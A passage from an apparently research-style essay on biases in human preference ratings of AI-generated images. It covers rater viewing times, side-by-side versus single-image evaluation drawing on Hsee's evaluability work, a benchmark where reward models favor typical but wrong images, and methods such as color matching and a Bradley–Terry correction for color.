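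With these numbers, however, the flawed picture loses even after one second. It would win only if fewer than about 32 percent of raters noticed the fault. That could happen if the fault is subtle, or if raters don't look for faults when they only have to state a preference. Unlike the earlier example, which gave quick and careful raters different weights, this calculation keeps the taste for color constant and changes only what raters notice.

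### How long raters look

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much time raters take, and the figures vary widely.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) made speed part of the design in *Finding the Subjective Truth*. They used phone apps to collect more than two million votes on images from four generators. A session contained up to three comparisons and took 12.5 seconds on average when people judged preference or coherence (how plausible and free of oddities an image is). That is about four seconds per comparison if the session was full, including the time to read the question and tap.

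The supplement to *HPSv3* reports how long raters spent on two example pairs. They averaged 9.6 seconds on one and 5.7 on the other, with individual times ranging from about 1 to 23 seconds. Two pairs are too few to establish the typical time in a dataset of more than a million comparisons.

People who judge art for research can be much slower. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 expert annotators compared pairs of paintings on several qualities. The software made them wait at least ten seconds before submitting, and their median times were between 21 and 28 seconds per pair. The work took about 108 hours, which helps explain why large datasets rarely use this procedure.

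| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Comparing generated images on a phone (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen) | About 4 seconds per pair in a full session |
| Comparing images for *HPSv3*, two examples | 5.7 and 9.6 seconds per pair |
| Comparing paintings (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*) | 21 to 28 seconds per pair |

*A citizen science toolkit to collect human perceptions of urban environments* (2024) reports a median of 3.7 seconds between ratings of street photographs. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five survey participants took about 25 seconds to rate an abstract painting directly and about 14 seconds to make a comparison. If this difference holds more widely, people may spend less time looking at each image when they compare images than when they rate them.

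A rater who spends four to ten seconds on a pair has two to five seconds for each image. That falls between the one-second and five-second conditions in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, where accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than at 20 seconds. Raters this quick therefore probably miss a moderate number of faults, but not most of them, at least if they are looking for them.

The results of Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen also suggest that a few seconds are enough to see some faults. Stable Diffusion 3 came last of the four generators when people chose the image they preferred, but second, ahead of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, when they judged coherence. Sessions for the two questions were equally short on average, so people apparently saw differences in coherence that had less influence on their preferences.

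Controls on speed don't guarantee that raters look carefully. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen imposed a five-second penalty on anyone who answered too fast and included test questions with obvious answers. These measures catch people who tap at random, but not someone who looks at both pictures and picks the brighter one without checking the hands for errors.

### Separating taste from missed faults

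Recorded response times could make it easy to test whether quick raters favor surface features, but none of the papers on these datasets relates response time to the image chosen. Such a test would need to account for the difference in quality between the two images, because people usually decide faster when one is clearly better. If the clearly better images also happen to be more vivid, quick choices will seem to favor color even if speed has no effect.

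It would be better to compare quick and slow raters on the same pair. The data behind *HPSv3* would suit this, since several people judged each newly annotated pair and their times varied more than tenfold. A researcher could measure the saturation of both images and check whether the slower raters chose the more saturated one less often. But slow raters may also be more careful or know more about art. The same problem affects the nonsignificant link that Mannering and colleagues found between longer survey times and less bias toward attractive faces.

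Assigning viewing time at random, as Kamali and colleagues did, solves this problem. The experiment would also need four versions of each generated picture, undamaged and damaged, each with and without extra color. If a short look changes what people like, their preference for the vivid undamaged version over the plain undamaged one should shrink as they look longer. If a short look only hides faults, that preference should stay the same while the damaged versions lose votes with longer viewing. Both effects could occur at once, and the design would show how much each contributes.

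None of the experiments on viewing time covers this combination. Those that measured liking used paintings, drawings and photographs, while Kamali and colleagues used generated images but didn't ask which ones people preferred. Reymond and colleagues deliberately avoided garish colors. A longer look might have little effect on the appeal of moderate color but turn people against the extreme saturation that heavy tuning can produce. The experiment should therefore include several levels of saturation, some well past the point where ratings usually peak.

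## Side-by-side comparison and the wording of the question

In most preference datasets and leaderboards, raters compare images, but people often look at a finished picture by itself. Decision-making researchers use the term "joint evaluation" for judging options together and "separate evaluation" for judging each one alone. The same people may rank two options differently in the two modes, even when asked the same question.

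### Why an attribute can matter more in a pair

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposes that some attributes are hard to judge alone because people don't know what a good value would be. Such an attribute has little influence when people see one option, but more when they can compare two. Comparison adds much less influence to an attribute that people can easily judge alone.

In one experiment, 202 students said how much they would pay for CD changers, players that hold several discs. One model had less distortion, and therefore better sound, while the other held more discs. Some students priced both models and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

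| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the models | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the range on the market | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Students with no other information offered $24 more for the better-sounding model when they saw both, but $44 less when they saw only one. Few of them could have known whether 0.01 percent was a lot of distortion, while most had some idea whether 20 discs was a lot. Other students learned that distortion ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent, and they offered more for the better-sounding model whether they saw one model or both, so the reversal depended on students not knowing how to judge the distortion figures.

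Another of Hsee's experiments is closer to the choice between a vivid picture and a correct one. Students priced two secondhand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and no damage. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one tended to offer more for the undamaged dictionary, though that difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The shift in preference between seeing both and seeing one was highly significant. Hsee and colleagues explain that people can easily judge damage without a comparison, because they know that an item is either damaged or not and that undamaged is better.

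### A prediction about color and hands

Saturation, like the number of entries in a dictionary, may be hard to judge without a comparison. Viewers can recognize a malformed hand on its own, as they can a torn cover, because they know what a hand should look like. If so, showing images in pairs should make color count for more relative to anatomy.

Hsee's advice to manufacturers would then apply to developers too. He suggests seeking a direct comparison with a rival when one's product is better on an attribute that is hard to judge alone. A developer whose generator makes vivid pictures with occasional bad hands would do better on a leaderboard that pairs images than in a study that shows them one at a time.

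This is a prediction, and the opposite could happen. Unlike a torn cover, a bad hand may go unnoticed, in which case it can't affect the rating, and a normal hand in the other picture might draw attention to it. The table shows both possibilities for a vivid picture with a bad hand and a plain picture without one, using made-up effects on a seven-point rating.

| How raters see the pictures | Gain from vivid color | Loss from the bad hand | Lead of the vivid picture |
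|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Together, and comparison reveals only the color | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Together, and comparison also reveals the fault | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Comparison might help most with functional faults, such as slack guitar strings, which people often miss at a glance. Someone who knows little about guitars may still see which of two guitars looks wrong. But this works only if both images show the same part of the guitar, and two images made from one prompt often differ in pose and viewpoint.

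Color also differs from the attributes Hsee's hypothesis covers, where more is always better or always worse. As color gets stronger, ratings rise to a peak and then fall. Comparison could therefore hurt an oversaturated picture by showing raters how a natural one looks. This might be one reason the Vivid edits in *PREEN* lost on beauty in side-by-side comparisons, although nobody rated those edits alone.

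Viewers also have a reference for some colors, such as those of skin and grass, which they know roughly. They may therefore recognize excess color in a portrait without a second picture, but not in a painting of an imaginary castle. Raters can also acquire a reference through practice. Hsee and colleagues showed each of 294 students a single score that a university applicant had received on an unfamiliar exam, and asked them to rate her potential from 0 to 10.

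| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The range is 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew the range of scores gave clearly different ratings to scores that the others rated almost equally. Similarly, labelers who have judged thousands of generated images have probably learned the usual range of saturation, so their single-image ratings might resemble paired comparisons more than newcomers' ratings do.

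### Choosing between two and living with one

Someone choosing a picture for a poster may compare several candidates, but people who pass the poster will see only the chosen one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options side by side (joint evaluation) overestimate how much a difference of degree will matter when they later experience only the option they chose. People are less likely to overestimate a difference of kind, such as one option being good and the other bad.

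In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and rated how happy they would be on a scale from 1 to 9. One group considered four possible sales figures together, while the other students each saw only one.

| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who compared all four | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Students who saw only one | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

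Comparing the figures made a difference of degree seem larger. Students who compared them expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80, but the difference was only 0.7 points among students who each saw one figure. Comparison also made the difference of kind between no sales and 80 sales seem smaller, at 1.7 points instead of 5.0.

A second experiment used real experiences. Students could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students got one of the two combinations without a choice and rated their experience from −4 to 4. The average rating was 2.41 for those who wrote about a success and −0.71 for those who wrote about a failure. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed eating it.

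A moderate difference in saturation is like the difference between the chocolates, while the difference between a normal hand and a malformed one is like that between success and failure. Raters who compare two pictures might therefore give extra color too much weight, if the pictures are meant for people who will see only one. Extreme saturation is less likely to benefit from the comparison, because a garish picture may look bad even alone.

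The analogy is limited because Hsee and Zhang measured happiness with sales, chocolates and memories, and did not vary the color of a picture. The reduced difference between no sales and 80 sales may also depend on the other options in view. Hsee and Zhang suspect that people underestimate a difference in kind when the two values are close together compared with the other options. This could happen when labelers rank four or more images at once, but there is less reason to expect it with two.

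Joint evaluation can also be the right choice. Hsee and Zhang give the example of a woman who buys a dress for a party, where people will compare it with other dresses. An advertisement that appears among competing advertisements is in a similar position. They also recommend joint evaluation when the goal is to find the option with the most of some quality, as when a college looks for the applicants with the greatest academic potential. Comparing pictures may likewise be the best way for a developer to learn which generator draws better hands.

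### Pictures judged alone and together

The two experiments on gloss fit the evaluability hypothesis well. Adults who ranked leaflets together strongly favored the glossy ones, while Silvia and colleagues' participants, who each saw only one kind of print, rated glossy and matte prints about equally. People may not know how shiny a print could be until they see another beside it. But the two experiments differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to comparison.

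The evaluability hypothesis also raises a doubt about the experiments on the chroma of photographs. Each participant rated several versions of the same photograph on scales, so the ratings may not have been separate evaluations. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. The experiments show that people can like extra color without making a forced choice, but not that they would rate a vivid photograph higher if they had never seen a plainer version.

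Skelton, Maule and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference*, compared ranking with single ratings more directly, though not with generated images. They used eight abstract patterns of colored rectangles. The colors in each pattern lay along a different line through gray, for example from blue to yellow. In Sussex, England, 19 people ranked the patterns by tapping their favorite on a screen, then their favorite of the remaining seven, and so on. Another 50 people saw each pattern alone and rated it.

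Ranking and rating gave similar results, with the same peak, but ratings seemed less sensitive to differences in preference. Ranking may detect small preferences that ratings miss, or it may exaggerate differences that people would otherwise hardly care about. Laeng and colleagues suspect that forced choices exaggerate in this way. The similar preference curves are compatible with both explanations.

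The study isn't a strong test of the evaluability hypothesis. A preference reversal requires a trade-off, such as between an image with more color and one with a better-drawn hand, but these patterns differed only in their colors. The lines of color differed in hue and had the same maximum saturation, so the study doesn't show how side-by-side comparison affects a preference for saturation. The two groups also consisted of different people, and those who ranked the patterns saw them at a smaller size.

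The study does show why the method matters when researchers compare groups. Skelton and colleagues also tested the Chachi, an Indigenous people of Ecuador. Chachi participants in the capital, Quito, ranked the patterns in nearly the opposite order from the Sussex participants, which is a warning against treating one group's taste as universal. Chachi participants in the rainforest rated the patterns singly and showed no significant preference. Skelton and colleagues conclude that this group has no strong preference among the patterns, noting that the same method did reveal expected preferences for familiar objects. Still, a less sensitive method could have missed a weak preference.

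Studies that compare single ratings with paired choices usually change two things at once: how many pictures raters see, and whether they give a rating or make a choice. Hsee's experiments kept the form of the answer the same by having everyone name a price. A similar experiment with generated pictures would ask every rater to score quality from 1 to 7. Some would see only a vivid picture with a bad hand, some only a plain picture of the same scene with a normal hand, and some would see and score both. If the vivid picture did relatively better when raters saw both, that would suggest comparison favored the surface feature, while a relatively worse result would suggest it helped raters notice the bad hand.

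### Asking only whether the picture fits the prompt

Changing the question may help even if raters still see pairs. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* used images from ProtoBias, a benchmark in which the correct image shows something unusual and the wrong one shows something more typical. One prompt calls for an animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat and a branch that doesn't match the prompt.

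The full benchmark has 45,400 such pairs from three generators. Each wrong image breaks one condition, such as a number, color or position. Two vision-language models checked each image against its own description, and the researchers kept only pairs in which both images passed. The correct and wrong images also had almost the same average score on an automatic measure of visual quality (76.34 and 76.21), so the wrong ones had no obvious technical advantage.

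Six people with graduate-level training judged 900 of the pairs. The instructions were to choose the image that matched the prompt better, or neither, and to ignore realism, beauty and how common the subject was unless the prompt mentioned them. The table shows how often the majority chose the correct image and how often automatic metrics scored it higher.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
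| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

PickScore and HPSv2 did worse than random guessing, so they usually scored the typical but wrong image higher. Training on human choices can't be the only cause, because CLIPScore, which uses CLIP without any training on preferences, did about as badly. Both reward models may have inherited CLIP's bias toward familiar subjects.

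People were much better at this task. Some of their apparent errors may come from faulty pairs, where the supposedly correct image was wrong or the supposedly wrong one was correct. A person who checked 900 other images against their descriptions disagreed with the automatic filter's decision to keep or reject an image in 14 percent of cases.

The comparison with GPT-5 is not entirely fair, because people saw both images side by side, while GPT-5 rated one image at a time on a four-point scale. Ties counted as failures and could be common with only four possible ratings, so an accuracy of 56 percent doesn't mean that GPT-5 rated the wrong image higher in the other 44 percent of cases. A fairer comparison would show both images to GPT-5 or a newer model, or show people only one image at a time.

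The human result is encouraging for using people to check reward models, because it shows that raters can put correctness ahead of a more familiar picture when the instructions ask them to. But no second group was asked a general question, such as which picture they preferred, so we can't tell how much the wording helped. Many people would presumably rather look at a cat than a cockroach, and someone who asked only for "an animal" might well prefer the cat even though the branch is wrong.

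Typicality is also not a surface feature, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same instructions would stop raters from favoring vivid color or gloss. In the face experiment by Mannering and colleagues, asking raters about fidelity reduced their preference for attractive faces but didn't eliminate it. The number of branches may be easier than fidelity to judge separately from the rest of the picture, because raters can count branches.

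The ProtoBias researchers also trained their own metric, ProtoScore, on about 12,000 examples from the benchmark. Training needed no human preferences, because the correct answers were known from the way the images were made, and it took only about six hours on one graphics processor. ProtoScore chose the correct image in 91 to 98 percent of test pairs, but these had the same structure as the training pairs. On TIFA160, a separate benchmark of human ratings of how well images match their prompts, it reached 68.4 percent, below VQAScore's 71.2 percent. Its success on ProtoBias may therefore partly reflect features peculiar to that benchmark's pairs.

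### Asking separate questions

A developer can ask raters about color, anatomy and agreement with the prompt separately. In Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's study, asking only about preference would have hidden Stable Diffusion 3's strength in coherence.

The cost grows with the number of questions, and the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues required up to seven answers per pair. Separate questions also don't guarantee independent answers, because of the halo effect. Giving each question to different raters would prevent one answer from influencing another, but the look of the picture could still influence each rater.

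Researchers could easily test this by adding color to an image and asking raters about its anatomy. The added color doesn't change the anatomy, so any improvement in the anatomy rating would be an error. They could then compare raters who answer only the anatomy question with raters who also give an overall verdict.

### Describing each picture before ranking

Raters could also be made to inspect each picture before they compare. Hsee and Zhang describe a man who bought the uglier of two pairs of loudspeakers because it sounded slightly better in a direct comparison. At home its appearance annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. They suggest he should have listened to each pair in a different room, written down his impression and taken a break in between. In a less demanding version, both pairs stay in one room, but he studies each in turn and writes down an impression before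 moving on.

A rating task could adapt Hsee and Zhang's procedure by showing one image at a time and asking for a short description and a list of faults before the final ranking. Hsee and Zhang proposed the procedure but didn't test it. ImageReward's raters similarly graded each image before ranking, which may have contributed to that reward model's weaker bias toward attractive faces.

If writing down their reasons took raters an extra 20 seconds per pair, a million comparisons would take about 5,600 more hours. It could also introduce a new bias. Hsee and Zhang cite earlier research suggesting that people who analyze their reasons give too much weight to what is easy to put into words. A rater can write "six fingers" more easily than explain why the light feels right. This bias might be useful when the aim is to find errors, but it could make ratings of beauty worse.

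### Rating images one at a time

Single-image ratings avoid direct comparison, but they need more work for the same precision. Wu and colleagues collected rankings of four images at a time, which would become about 430,000 single ratings. If ratings are also less sensitive, as they seemed to be in Sussex, a study would need even more. A difference half as large relative to the random variation takes about four times as many ratings to detect equally well.

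To prevent comparisons from memory, each rater should see only one image per prompt. Even then, raters will learn what generated images usually look like. Alvero and colleagues found that seeing very attractive generated faces made people less likely to recommend other applicants, so the order of images could matter. Randomizing the order spreads the effect across generators but doesn't remove it.

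Hsee's remedy for reversals, telling people the range of the difficult attribute, would probably be counterproductive if raters already give color too much weight. It worked for the CD changers because it made students who saw only one model pay more attention to distortion. Showing raters examples of low and high saturation would make single ratings more sensitive to color. The method would suit an attribute that deserves more attention, such as faults in the way objects work, and raters could see examples of detached straps and slack strings before they start.

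### Matching the colors first

A researcher could also equalize how colorful two images are before showing them. If one image has an average chroma of 40 and the other 25, multiplying every pixel's chroma by 0.8 in the first and 1.28 in the second brings both averages to 32. The researcher could equalize brightness in the same way. These adjustments take little computation and no extra time from raters.

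None of the image studies tested color matching. A picture of a foggy street should have weaker colors than one of a carnival, so equalizing them could make both look wrong. Raters would also be judging pictures that neither generator made. Color matching therefore suits questions about anatomy or the number of objects better than questions about beauty. Even for those questions, two images with the same average color strength may not be equally appealing, since one could have a single bright red coat and the other a faint tint everywhere.

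Color matching would be safer as a check on a leaderboard. If two generators rank in the same order when raters judge color-matched copies of their images, color probably doesn't explain the difference between them. If the order changes, the developer should find out whether raters were rewarding better use of color or just more of it.

### Correcting the votes afterward

Some leaderboards for language models adjust their rankings for style, such as the length of an answer. The same approach could work for images by adding a term for color to the Bradley–Terry model:

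P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + w × (C(A) − C(B)))))

Here s is the strength of each generator, C is the chroma of its image, and w is how much one extra unit of chroma affects the choice. Suppose A's images average 10 units more chroma than B's, w is 0.03, and A wins 60 percent of votes. A's total advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Color accounts for roughly 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 of this, which leaves 0.11. With equally colorful images, A would win about 53 percent of votes.

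This correction uses votes the leaderboard already has, but it works only if color varies within each generator's output. If A's images were always 10 units more vivid than B's, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether raters preferred the color or something else about A. Because ratings rise and then fall as color becomes more vivid, the model should also allow for a curve instead of a constant w.

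The estimate of w has the same weakness as any regression on recorded choices. If the regression attributes some of the effect of better hands to color, the correction will remove votes that A deserved. Researchers could avoid this problem by estimating w from an experiment where raters compare copies of one image with different amounts of color.

Even a perfect estimate of color's effect on votes wouldn't settle whether to remove it, because users who like vivid pictures have a reason to prefer a generator that makes them. A leaderboard could publish one ranking based on the votes as cast and another adjusted for color, so that developers could see how much of a generator's lead would remain without its stronger colors.
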